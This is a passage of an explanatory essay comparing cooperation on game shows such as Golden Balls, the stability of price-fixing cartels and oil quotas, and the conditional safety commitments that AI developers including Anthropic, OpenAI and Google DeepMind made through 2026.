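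Van den Assem and colleagues also describe a 2008 study, which two of them worked on, of risk-taking on the game show *Deal or No Deal*. Unlucky contestants who had only thousands of euros left to play for took risks as if the money hardly mattered. The team then ran a classroom version with average prizes of €40 for one group and €400 for another. Students became more cautious as the amounts rose within their own game, but the two groups made similar choices overall. Their choices also resembled those on the television show, where the average prize was about €400,000.

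If cooperation works the same way, the 73% rate for small jackpots is weak evidence of how people would behave if £500 were the most they could win. They might treat it as serious money and steal as often as contestants with £50,000 did. The plateau could also begin at a sum other than £1,500 in a game with larger or smaller prizes.

### Votes, lies and promises

The earlier rounds gave finalists reasons to like or distrust each other. The researchers could usually work out who had voted against whom from the discussions and the vote counts. They found that contestants were about 21 percentage points less likely to split with someone who had tried to vote them off. Only 28 finalists were in this position, so the estimate is imprecise, with an error range of about 4 to 39 points.

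Van den Assem and colleagues interpret this as reciprocity and consider three alternatives. People may vote against contestants who already seem uncooperative, but then votes from other players should also predict stealing, and they did not. Contestants may take the vote as a warning that the other person will steal, but finalists did not split less often with people they had voted against. Or contestants may want to show that they won't let others mistreat them, but none said so when the host asked them to explain their choice. With so few cases, it is hard to rule out any of these completely, but reciprocity seems the most likely explanation.

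Finalists, by contrast, seem to have forgiven lies. Of the eventual finalists, 41% had misrepresented their hidden balls in the first round and 36% in the second, but their partners were no less likely to split with them. The researchers compare this to bluffing in poker, which players expect and do not take personally. Burton-Chellew and West, however, found that finalists who had exaggerated the value of their cash balls received less cooperation than honest ones, while those who had hidden a killer ball did not. This makes some sense, because exaggerating is less excusable than hiding a killer ball to survive. But their result rests on 30 contestants, and the larger study found no significant effect of either kind of lie.

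Cooperation also varied with age and sex. Among 20-year-olds, men were about 22 percentage points less likely to split than women. Men's cooperation rose by more than one point with each year of age, while women's hardly changed. From the age of 46, men were significantly more likely to split than women. Students behaved no differently from other contestants of similar age and education, which is mildly reassuring for laboratory research because it relies heavily on students.

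A promise to split was the best predictor of a contestant's choice. About 53% of finalists made an explicit promise, such as agreeing to split or ruling out stealing, and they were 31 percentage points more likely to split than the rest. Van den Assem's team did not count vaguer statements, such as a contestant's wish for both of them to split. The promise may not have caused the choice, since people who had already decided to split could make one without lying.

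In *Malleable Lies* (2019), Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder found that contestants who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to cooperate. A contestant who says "I came here to split" and then steals has not strictly lied. People who plan to steal but dislike lying may prefer words they can later defend as true.

Gestures were a less reliable sign of cooperation than explicit promises. Darai and Grätz found that players cooperated more when both promised not to steal and shook hands on it, but that a handshake without mutual promises was associated with more successful stealing.

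### Did contestants respond to what they expected?

Contestants were not more likely to split when their partner had promised to. If anything, they were 8 percentage points less likely to, though this result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Conditional cooperators should have split more often after a promise, because it was such a good sign that their partner would split.

Van den Assem and colleagues also checked whether contestants responded to their partner's age, sex and other characteristics. Contestants split significantly more often with highly educated partners, but no other characteristic had a significant effect, and neither did all the characteristics together. The researchers also used each contestant's promise and background to estimate their chance of splitting. Contestants whose partners had a higher estimated chance were no more likely to split themselves.

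This is what the researchers mean by finding little conditional cooperation. But the test requires two things to be true at once. Contestants have to use a clue to predict what their partner will do, and they have to want to match it. Their response to a promise is roughly

(rise in the expected chance that the partner splits) × (change in own chance of splitting per point of that rise)

Suppose that contestants become half a percentage point more likely to split for every point increase in how likely they think their partner is to split. If they correctly recognized that a promise made their partner 31 points more likely to split, they would become about 15 points more likely to split themselves. If they ignored the promise, their behavior would not change, even though they had the same desire to cooperate with cooperators. An estimated effect of zero could therefore mean either that contestants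 do not care what their partner does or that they cannot predict it.

Contestants' choices do seem to be difficult to predict. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showed 615 people 20 clips each of the final conversations and paid them for accurately guessing whether a contestant would split or steal. They were right 53.5% of the time. Since 54% of the contestants in the clips split, always guessing "split" would have done about as well. Some participants learned the contestant's real choice after each guess, but this did not make them more accurate.

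A machine-learning model correctly predicted 65.6% of choices by contestants who were not in its training data. Its inputs included the contestant's age, the size of the jackpot, facial expressions and explicit promises. The conversations and circumstances therefore contained useful information that human viewers mostly missed, partly because nearly all contestants said they intended to split and viewers had to notice how they said it.

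Finalists had spent a whole show with their partner, so they may have been better judges than people who watched a short clip. But van den Assem and colleagues cite similar evidence from a Dutch show with the same final game. Viewers there rated contestants who went on to cooperate as only 7 percentage points more likely to do so than those who went on to defect.

Contestants punished partners who had voted against them, so they did care how the other person behaved. The researchers therefore think it more likely that contestants failed to predict their partner's choice than that they were indifferent to it. This is plausible, but contestants could resent a past vote without wanting to match their partner's next choice.

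Many contestants may have decided whether to split or steal before the game began. Burton-Chellew and West studied the private interviews that the producers recorded before each game, when contestants did not yet know who their partner would be or how much money they would play for. Of the 148 contestants who clearly stated a plan, 68 intended to split and 80 to steal. Overall, 70% later did as they had said. The other 30% changed their minds, about equally often in each direction, so the game still had some influence.

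The payoffs make the result even harder to interpret. Stealing pays more than splitting only if the partner splits, so a believable promise to split makes stealing more attractive to contestants who mainly want money and splitting more expensive for those who only want to look generous. Conditional cooperators might respond to the same promise by splitting more often, which could offset these effects. Cooperation could therefore fall slightly after a promise even if many contestants were conditional cooperators.

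There may have been no drop. Burton-Chellew and West found that contestants were more likely to split after a partner's promise, though their result was also just short of significance (p = 0.06). They used fewer episodes, a slightly different definition of a promise and a different set of other factors. Since the two analyses cover overlapping episodes but point in opposite directions, the safest reading is that neither team could reliably measure any effect of promises on partners.

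Van den Assem and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation is not very important when people have to guess what others will do. The evidence supports this for strangers who have known each other for one episode and have 20 seconds to talk. This is consistent with Clark and Sefton's finding that second movers responded strongly to the first mover's choice, because those second movers could see that choice before making their own.

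## Where the game shows disagree and what they cannot show

Larger prizes made no clear difference to cooperation on *Friend or Foe*. On *Golden Balls*, cooperation fell as the prize grew, up to a prize of about £1,500. On a Dutch show with the same final choice, contestants seemed to cooperate more as the prize grew.

### The Dutch show

In *A Public Dilemma*, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2006) analyzed all 69 episodes of *Deelt ie 't of deelt ie 't niet?* ("Will he share or not?"), which ran in the spring of 2002. Five contestants competed individually on trivia questions, and after each of the first two rounds the top earner eliminated another contestant. After the third, the top earner chose one of the other two as a partner for the final. The finalists pooled their earnings, made short speeches to each other, and each secretly chose to share or grab.

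Prizes ranged from €380 to €26,600, with a median of €1,683. Median disposable income for full-time workers was then about €1,200 a month. Of the finalists, 43% shared, and the rate was higher among women (55%) than men (36%).

Belot and colleagues estimated that each extra €1,000 raised the chance of sharing by about 4 percentage points, but the evidence is thin. When they divided the games at the median prize, 41% of contestants shared below it and 44% above it. With about 69 decisions in each half, the margin of error for that difference runs from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of 20. The model behind the 4-point estimate also measures prizes in euros, which gives the few largest prizes a lot of influence. The estimate can't hold across the whole range of prizes, because at that rate the share of contestants who cooperate would exceed 100% at about €16,000.

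The table compares the three shows. *Golden Balls* appears twice because two teams analyzed it independently. Burton-Chellew and West used the first three series, and van den Assem and colleagues used every series.

| Show | Country | Decisions | Typical prize | Cooperation rate | Effect of larger prizes | Response to partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Friend or Foe* | United States | 630 | $3,314 (mean) | 45% | None detected | None detected in first season; some response to traits in second |
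| *Deelt ie 't of deelt ie 't niet?* | Netherlands | 138 | €1,683 (median) | 43% | Higher cooperation, weak evidence | None to traits; mixed evidence on promises |
| *Golden Balls*, all series | United Kingdom | 574 | £4,300 (median) | 53% | Lower cooperation, then flat | Only to education; possibly less cooperation after a promise |
| *Golden Balls*, first three series | United Kingdom | 286 | £5,460 (median) | 50% | Lower cooperation | Women responded to partner's sex; possibly more cooperation after a promise |

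### Why the effect of stakes differs

The results for stakes may conflict less than they seem to. On *Golden Balls*, cooperation fell as jackpots grew, but only up to about £1,500, or 11% of the show's average jackpot. The same fraction of the average prize would be about $370 on *Friend or Foe* and €330 on the Dutch show, where the average was €2,977. No Dutch pair played for so little. The only *Friend or Foe* pairs that did had the $200 minimum, and they cooperated somewhat more than the rest. That difference could be chance, but it is in the direction that the "big peanuts" explanation predicts.

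The comparison between shows favors the idea that contestants judged a prize against what was normal for the game, rather than by its absolute amount. If the absolute amount mattered, the fall should also have appeared on *Friend or Foe*, where many pairs played for less than $2,600, roughly the value of £1,500 at the time. Cooperation on that show was almost identical below and above $3,000, and with 630 decisions, a gap of 20 points would have been obvious. However, the shows also differed in how contestants won their prizes.

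On the two quiz shows, pairs with large prizes may have differed from the others in ways that hid a fall in cooperation. *Coöperatie in spelshows*, Van den Assem and van Dolder's Dutch-language review of the three shows, suggests income as one such difference. Education could be another, but its effect would be small. *Golden Balls* contestants with higher education were about 9 percentage points more likely to split, though the evidence was borderline. Even if the share of graduates were 30 percentage points higher in large-prize pairs than in small-prize pairs, this would raise their cooperation rate by less than 3 points.

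Goodwill between partners might hide more of a fall in cooperation as stakes rose on *Friend or Foe*, because they had won the money as a team. It is less likely to explain the Dutch result, since those finalists had competed with each other until the final. The Dutch sample has only 69 games, so chance is the simplest explanation for its apparent rise in cooperation.

The American finding of "no effect" and the British finding of "a negative effect" are less precise than they sound, and they are almost compatible even before considering the differences between the games. The American data allow for a fall in cooperation of up to 9 points for each tenfold increase in the prize, while a single trend fitted to all the British *Golden Balls* jackpots falls by about 10.

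Newer shows with larger prizes could help test whether cooperation stays flat at higher stakes, but only if researchers recorded every decision. A clip of the £100,150 theft on *Golden Balls* is widely available online, but a collection of such clips would overrepresent dramatic betrayals and could not provide a cooperation rate.

### Did contestants respond to their partners?

In the second season of *Friend or Foe*, some contestants cooperated less with the kinds of people who had defected more in the first season. Van den Assem and colleagues found no such change on *Golden Balls*. Lack of time to learn probably does not explain the difference, since up to 214 episodes of *Golden Balls* had aired before some of the later contestants played, while second-season *Friend or Foe* contestants could have seen only 40 episodes of their show.

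Contestants could learn less from a partner's sex on *Golden Balls*, however, because the difference in how often men and women split reversed with age. In the 91 mixed pairs that Burton-Chellew and West studied, 47 women and 45 men split. A contestant who concluded from watching the show that men were less trustworthy would usually have gained little.

Burton-Chellew and West found that women in later series became more likely to split with other women and less likely to split with men, while men's behavior did not change. American women had also become warier of men. This could be learning, a shared stereotype or a coincidence. The statistical model tested many combinations of characteristics, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance.

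The larger British study doesn't rule out such a response. It estimated that contestants were 12 percentage points less likely to split with a man than with a woman, with a margin of error running from roughly 28 points less likely to 4 points more likely. The 21-point gap among American women in the second season is within that range. For race, the British estimate was close to zero, and its margin of error excludes a gap as large as the 22 points among white Americans. The shows may really differ on race, but only 8% of British finalists were not white, and the American figure is imprecise.

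Dutch contestants did not cooperate more with women either, although women shared more often. Contestants could probably have noticed this difference. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven asked people to predict choices on the show. They correctly expected more sharing from women and from players who volunteered a promise, though they predicted individual players' choices poorly.

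Lead players may also have neglected information about who was likely to share when they chose a partner, even though both a selfish player and a conditional cooperator would want a partner who shares. In 38 episodes, the lead player had to choose between a man and a woman. Belot and colleagues multiplied each candidate's estimated chance of sharing by the prize the pair would play for, and the result was higher for the woman in 37 of these episodes. The lead player chose her in only 20 of the 37. Many may have thought it fair to take the second-highest earner, as lead players did in 75% of all episodes. But if contestants neglected the information even here, their failure to use it in the final is weak evidence that they had no wish to cooperate with cooperators.

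The evidence on promises is equally inconclusive. In the 2006 draft, a partner's promise had no detectable effect. In the published version, according to van den Assem and van Dolder, a voluntary promise by the lead player made the other finalist somewhat more likely to share, but the effect was only marginally significant. A promise by the other finalist did not affect the lead player. The two British analyses of promises also disagreed.

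### Fairness or an audience?

The Dutch show provides a test of whether inequity aversion can explain cooperation on television. If an inequity-averse player dislikes being behind at least as much as being ahead, the player will share only if they think the partner is more likely to share than to grab.

Belot and colleagues prove that if players' expectations are correct, inequity aversion can sustain sharing only when each player shares at least half the time. If at least half of players would also rather take everything than have both get nothing, the minimum rises to two-thirds. Players actually shared 43% of the time. Excessive optimism about other players is unlikely to explain the gap, because viewers who watched recordings expected 42% to share. *Friend or Foe*, at 45%, also falls below the lower threshold, while *Golden Balls*, at 53%, meets only the lower one.

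Belot and colleagues suggest that contestants also cared about their reputation. Looking generous costs less with a partner who will probably grab, which could explain why contestants did not favor partners who were more likely to share. But if the embarrassment of grabbing stays the same as prizes grow, contestants should share less at higher stakes, the opposite of the Dutch estimate. The theory and the estimate can both be right only if something else about the games with large prizes made contestants more generous.

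An audience probably raises cooperation overall. Van den Assem and colleagues note that people are more considerate when others can observe them in most experiments, though not all, but a contestant may also fear looking like a "sucker". Burton-Chellew and West compare *Golden Balls* with laboratory games in which the same two people play for a known number of rounds. In those games, cooperation typically started at 50% to 60% and fell to about 20% by the end. The finalists' 50% looks closer to the opening rate, perhaps because they still had to face friends and colleagues after the show.

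Playing in front of an audience may also exaggerate the effect of stakes, because contestants are more likely to let the wish to look generous decide their choice when £500 is at stake than when £50,000 is. If they played *Golden Balls* anonymously, they might cooperate less at small jackpots, and cooperation might fall less as jackpots grow.

Van den Assem and van Dolder find it reassuring that laboratory versions of other game shows, some of them run anonymously, have reproduced the behavior seen on television. But those comparisons mainly involved risk and strategy. A person choosing how much risk to take has less reason to worry about looking greedy than one deciding whether to cooperate.

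### Contestants, talk and free money

The contestants were not a random sample. People applied to *Golden Balls*, and its producers auditioned them and chose what they called "a good mix of characters". A show about bluffing and stealing presumably attracts competitive people, which would lower cooperation slightly. Burton-Chellew and West suggest that applicants may also be unusually extroverted or fond of excitement, but the research they cite found no significant link between such traits and cooperation in one-shot games. Few contestants were very rich or very poor, so the shows provide little evidence about people for whom £50,000 is trivial.

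Selection is a smaller problem for estimating the effect of stakes in *Golden Balls*, because the producers chose contestants before anyone knew the jackpot. Deliberate rigging would be more serious, but van den Assem and van Dolder know of no proven case in any show used for research. An Italian satirical program accused the makers of the Italian *Deal or No Deal* of using actors, but it never substantiated the claim, and the two programs were competing for viewers.

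Talking before the choice probably raises cooperation, as it does in laboratory experiments. Some people who have said they will share don't want to become liars. The pressure to keep their word seems to depend on who raises the subject. In *Promises and cooperation* (2010), the published version of the Dutch research, players who volunteered a promise were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than those who did not. When the presenter asked players for their intentions, their promises did not predict whether they would cooperate. In the earlier draft, 19 of the 20 players the presenter asked said they would share.

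On *Golden Balls*, contestants who started laughing during the final conversation were more likely to split, while pairs who touched each other were less likely to. Burton-Chellew and West suspect that some stealers used touch to manipulate their partners. As with promises, these correlations don't show how much cooperation the conversation itself caused.

The money had also never belonged to the contestants. A cooperator who met a stealer lost no savings, which probably made cooperation easier. The Dutch results support this indirectly, because contestants shared less when they had earned more of the pot themselves. Each additional 10% of the pot that a player had contributed lowered the chance of sharing by about 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model. Lead players shared 33% of the time, compared with 52% for the partners they chose. Among players who had contributed between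 30% and 70% of the pot, lead players and chosen partners behaved similarly, so the difference probably comes more from their contributions than from their roles.

### When cooperating with a defector costs nothing

The weak prisoner's dilemma probably raises cooperation too. To see how much cheaper it makes splitting, suppose that two stealers each received a quarter of the jackpot instead of nothing, while a splitter who met a stealer still got nothing. The game would then be a standard prisoner's dilemma. With a £50,000 jackpot, the expected cost of splitting would be:

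| Chance that the other player steals | Actual show | Stealers each get a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £25,000 | £25,000 |
| 50% | £12,500 | £18,750 |
| 100% | £0 | £12,500 |

The change makes no difference to someone who fully trusts the other player, but makes cooperation much more expensive for someone who doesn't.

It is hard to tell how much the weak form of the dilemma raises cooperation, because the experimental benchmarks differ. Burton-Chellew and West describe a 1988 study by Rapoport in which 53% of 138 people cooperated in a one-shot weak prisoner's dilemma, the same rate as on *Golden Balls*. Belot and colleagues put the usual rate in anonymous one-shot experiments with the standard game at 20% to 30%. By that benchmark, cooperation on television is surprisingly high for such large prizes, and the weaker dilemma could account for most of the gap. But Burton-Chellew and West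 also cite an average of 47% across 130 prisoner's dilemma experiments, which is close to the rates on all three shows and would make televised cooperation ordinary.

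## Cartels and production quotas worth billions

Companies and governments have faced social dilemmas worth billions, more than any experimenter can offer players. One example is a cartel, a group of rivals that agree to raise prices or limit output. All the members earn more if they hold back than if they compete. But a member that secretly undercuts the agreed price, or sells more than its share, earns even more as long as the others keep to the agreement. Successful cartels harm customers by raising prices, and nearly all such agreements between companies are now illegal in the United States and the European Union. This section considers them only as evidence on whether rivals can restrain themselves when a lot of money is at stake.

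Levenstein and Suslow set out the basic problem in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). Suppose that n identical firms share a monopoly profit equally in every period. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which competition drives everyone's profit to zero. As in other repeated games, holding back pays only if the discount factor, δ (the value today of a dollar in the next period), is high enough. Here the condition is

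δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain a cartel, and ten firms need at least 0.9. The size of the profit does not change these thresholds, as long as future profits are as large as present ones.

### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow compared samples that researchers had drawn from prosecutions, from public records of legal cartels, and from export associations that governments had exempted from competition law. They also collected case studies of 19 industries. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), they added 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The average duration depends heavily on where the cases came from:

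| Sample | Average duration |
|---|---|
| 28 international cartels from 1920–1939 that ended before World War II | 3.7 years |
| US price-fixing prosecutions, 1955–1997 | 5.4 years |
| 81 international cartels convicted since 1990 | 8.1 years |
| Legal Japanese export cartels | 10 years |
| 50 cartels from the 19 case studies | 14 years |

Individual cartels varied even more. Of the 81 convicted cartels, 30% lasted less than five years and 23% more than ten. The case studies included cartels that collapsed within a year and the De Beers diamond cartel, which lasted a century before its first breakdown. The median duration in the case studies was six years, but a few very long-lived cartels raised the average.

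Levenstein and Suslow suggest comparing cartels with new firms. In the United States, 61.5% of firms that entered an industry between 1963 and 1982 left it within five years. Cartels are not unusually fragile by that low standard.

### What ended them

In the case studies, competition from new producers ended just over a third of the 50 cartels, disputes over how to share the profits ended about a quarter, and cheating ended only three. In other samples of international cartels, "cheating and disagreement" accounts for between 24% and 59% of breakdowns, but this category covers both breaking an agreement and failing to reach one.

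The authorities ended most of the 81 convicted cartels:

| Main cause of breakup | Cartels | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Action by authorities, without a member volunteering for amnesty | 49 | 7.8 years |
| A member applied for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 years |
| Growth of outside producers | 7 | 6.4 years |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 years |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 years |

Applying for amnesty is also a form of defection, because the first member to confess can escape the punishment the others face. Among cartels whose cause of ending is known, 8% ended through cheating, and 29% ended through either cheating or an amnesty application.

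The decision to confess can depend on how profitable the cartel still is. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, gave the authorities evidence about a cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto, a large producer, had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention its cartel in another chemical, methylglucamine, where the two members controlled the whole world market.

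Levenstein and Suslow also found many cartels that survived cheating, whether members broke the rules occasionally or throughout the cartel's life.

### The vitamin cartels

In the summer of 1989, executives from Roche of Switzerland, BASF of Germany and Rhône-Poulenc met in Basel and Zurich to fix the prices of vitamins A and E. Roche went on to organize cartels in 16 vitamin products with 20 other producers (Igami and Sugaya, 2021, *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*).

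The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 November 2001* (2003) puts the world market for bulk vitamins at about €3.25 billion in 1999. Vitamins A and E made up half the vitamin market. Between 1990 and 1998, the European price of vitamin A rose 40% and that of vitamin E rose 67%. Igami and Sugaya found that production costs had hardly changed.

The companies froze their market shares at 1988 levels. Each autumn they forecast the next year's demand and drew up a "budget", which converted each company's share into tonnes for the world, each region and each country. Managers met every three months to compare sales. They could check one another's reports against customs statistics, because each company made a given vitamin at only one or two plants, usually in its home country. A vitamin A producer that was selling above its quota had to slow its sales. If it was still well over at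 the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the others.

Quarterly checks limited how much a cheater could gain before the others found out. Igami and Sugaya consider an annual discount factor of about 0.8 reasonable. In the simple model above, a cartel that took a year to detect cheating could have at most five equal members, since 1 − 1/5 is 0.8. If detection took three months, the quarterly discount factor would be the fourth root of 0.8, or about 0.95, and the cartel could have up to 18.

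Six of the 16 cartels collapsed in 1994 or 1995, while the other ten lasted until prosecution loomed in 1999. To find out why, Igami and Sugaya estimated demand and costs for four products and compared what a company could gain by exceeding its quota for three months with the future profits it would lose. For vitamins A and E and beta carotene, the lost profits exceeded the gain throughout. For vitamin C, the gain was probably larger by the time the cartel collapsed in August 1995. The exact result depends on the assumed discount factor, but the difference between the products fits the theory well.

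Competition from firms outside the cartel had made restricting vitamin C output less profitable. More than 20 Chinese firms had entered the market by 1995, yet the cartel had set that year's quotas on the assumption that outside supply would stop growing. Demand weakened at the same time. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course*, Igami and Sugaya concluded that the cartel might have survived either problem alone.

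The remaining cartels ended in a different kind of defection when Rhône-Poulenc applied for amnesty in the United States in January 1999. Within two months, Roche and BASF had pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $725 million in fines. DW's *Record Fines for Vitamin Cartels* (2001) reports that the European Commission later imposed fines of €855 million, including €462 million for Roche.

### Oil quotas

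Governments also restrict output together. Members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), along with partners such as Russia and Kazakhstan, set production targets to support the price of oil. A country that exceeds its target sells extra barrels at a price that the others' restraint keeps high. Levenstein and Suslow excluded state-run cartels from their review because governments also pursue economic stability and political influence. A country may therefore comply with its oil quota for reasons other than profit.

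In July 2024, OPEC announced that Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia had submitted plans to make up for overproduction in the first half of the year. On average, Iraq had exceeded its target of 4 million barrels a day by about 197,000, or 5%, and Kazakhstan had exceeded its target of 1.47 million by about 103,000, or 7%. At $80 a barrel, Iraq's extra oil was worth nearly $3 billion.

The promise to compensate did not stop the overproduction. By OPEC's estimates, Kazakhstan produced about 1.85 million barrels a day in March 2025, 26% above its target. Oil companies had just completed an expansion of the Tengiz field that cost tens of billions of dollars, so holding back had become much more expensive. Staying within a target does not always show restraint, because some countries cannot produce more.

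### Does cheating rise when there is more to gain?

In theory, cheating is most tempting when current profits are unusually high compared with future ones, as in a temporary boom. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed earlier studies and found mixed evidence on whether booms weaken cartels. American export cartels ended more often in downturns that members could have anticipated. Before World War I, members of German cartels became impatient with the restrictions when business improved. Among companies that rigged bids for highway contracts, average bids fell when employment rose, as the theory predicts. In their own study of 81 cartels, Levenstein and Suslow concluded that business cycles had no significant effect on breakups.

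However, breakups are a poor test of the theory. Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts that firms will lower their prices in a boom to keep the cartel together, so a cartel that behaves as predicted will not break up. A boom in the whole economy may also have little to do with how much one company could gain by cheating.

The American electrical equipment conspiracy of the 1950s more closely resembles a single large decision. About 40 manufacturers fixed the prices of 20 products with annual sales of $2 billion. For switchgear, which customers bought in small and frequent orders, the companies took turns submitting the winning bid, rotating every two weeks. This did not work for turbine generators, because one order could be worth a year's sales, so the companies had to stay in regular contact instead. Very large orders therefore made restraint harder to organize, but not impossible.

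Large customers should have a similar effect, since a company can gain more by undercutting its rivals on one big contract. American export cartels did break up sooner when they sold to more concentrated markets, but the study of 81 cartels found no significant effect of customer concentration.

There is better evidence that cartels become less stable when a member needs money immediately. In the same study, a cartel was about 3.4 times as likely to break up from within in a given year if a member's income did not cover its interest payments. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) examined more than 500 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. These cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, presumably because companies then placed less value on future profits.

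### The cartels that researchers miss

Most of the recent cases come from prosecutions, so they exclude cartels that were never detected, some of which may have lasted longer than any in the sample. Prosecutors also date a cartel from the first agreement they can prove, which may be years after it began.

Failed attempts create the opposite bias. If rivals meet once and cannot agree, they may leave no record, and prosecutors have little reason to pursue them. If there were one unrecorded attempt that collapsed after six months for each of the 81 convicted cartels, the average duration would fall from 8.1 years to 4.3.

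Changes in enforcement can also distort average cartel durations. Levenstein and Suslow cite a model by Harrington and Chang in which tougher enforcement makes the least stable cartels collapse immediately. The cartels that authorities catch soon afterward are therefore older on average, even though collusion has become harder.

Studies of legal cartels avoid some of these problems, because members had less reason to hide. But governments sometimes helped run those cartels, as Japan did with its export cartels, so the fact that they lasted a long time is only weak evidence that companies can keep cooperating on their own. None of the samples shows how often rivals manage to start cooperating. An average duration of eight years is therefore not comparable to the 45% cooperation rate on *Friend or Foe*, which includes every pair that faced the choice.

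### What kept restraint going

The samples are more useful for comparing cartels that lasted with those that did not. About 80% of the 81 cartels exchanged sales information to monitor members, and a similar share assigned customers or regions to particular companies. A third had agreed in advance how to compensate members whose sales fell short of their quotas. In a given year, cartels with such an agreement were 86% less likely to break up from within than otherwise similar cartels.

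Cartels that had retaliated against a member were about four times as likely to break up from within as those that had not. Retaliation may result from conflict more than it causes collapse, since it often accompanied disputes about the agreement's terms. Similarly, companies that can agree on compensation may already trust each other more than most.

The number of members had no clear effect, although the simple model predicts that larger groups will be less stable. One likely reason is that large cartels usually relied on a trade association to organize them. Cartels with an active trade association were 78% less likely to break up from within, but the authorities were about 2.5 times as likely to end them, perhaps because the associations left more evidence.

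Cartel members could keep to their agreements out of self-interest alone, without guilt about cheating or concern for fairness. They met repeatedly, could often detect cheating within months, and expected to profit from each other's restraint for years. *Golden Balls* finalists had seconds to talk, could not check a promise before acting on it, and had no later round in which to retaliate. A company that expects one decision to free it from its rivals for good would be closer to the finalists' position, even if it had kept to a cartel agreement for a decade.

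## What AI developers have done when restraint was costly

An AI developer that delays a model to reduce risk usually expects to lose sales or fall behind its rivals, whereas cartel members hold back because they expect to profit. Developers have promised this kind of restraint since 2023 and practiced some of it in 2026.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic (2026) described the rules as if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

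This promise applied regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic also hoped they would copy it, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards it had promised, applying them to some models at what it called "reasonable costs". The changelog in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in the same month the company narrowed its security standard, which no longer had to cover theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not warrant such protection. That may be right, but a company that writes its own rules can loosen them around the time it has to meet them.

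### What replaced it

Anthropic replaced the pledge on February 24, 2026, before reaching the capability levels at which it expected safeguards to become much harder. It said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies to act, and that governments had moved slowly. It also said that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

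Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the measures it plans to take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

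An appendix to the policy covers three situations in which competitors' conduct matters. These are the terms in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026:

| Situation | Condition | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
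| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that all competitors who have, or will soon have, a highly capable frontier model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard significantly improves on its own, and could introduce it at similar or lower effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

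A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Neither promise to delay applies to less capable models.

Both are conditional commitments, meaning promises to hold back that apply only if rivals also hold back or while some other stated condition is met. The first applies when Anthropic is well ahead and waiting would hurt it least, and the second applies when its competitors are already being careful. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that originally worried Anthropic. In that case, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it goes ahead largely because rivals would create the danger anyway, its board and the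 trust that helps oversee the company must explicitly approve the risk report.

Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions are met. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards.

Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to continue, but every developer can reason the same way. If each waits for strong evidence that the others are safe, all of them may continue even though each would have held back if the others had.

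### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some safeguards depend on what rivals do. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

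OpenAI can therefore drop some of its safeguards if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic may have to delay if its rivals are careful. OpenAI's rule may have changed since. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

### Summer 2026

*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving access customer by customer. OpenAI initially limited the release, which was the first delay of the summer. This is evidence that a government can get a developer to hold back, but it is little evidence of what developers would do on their own.

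In July, employees of frontier developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. They warned that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask their employers to pause, and the statement did not bind any company.

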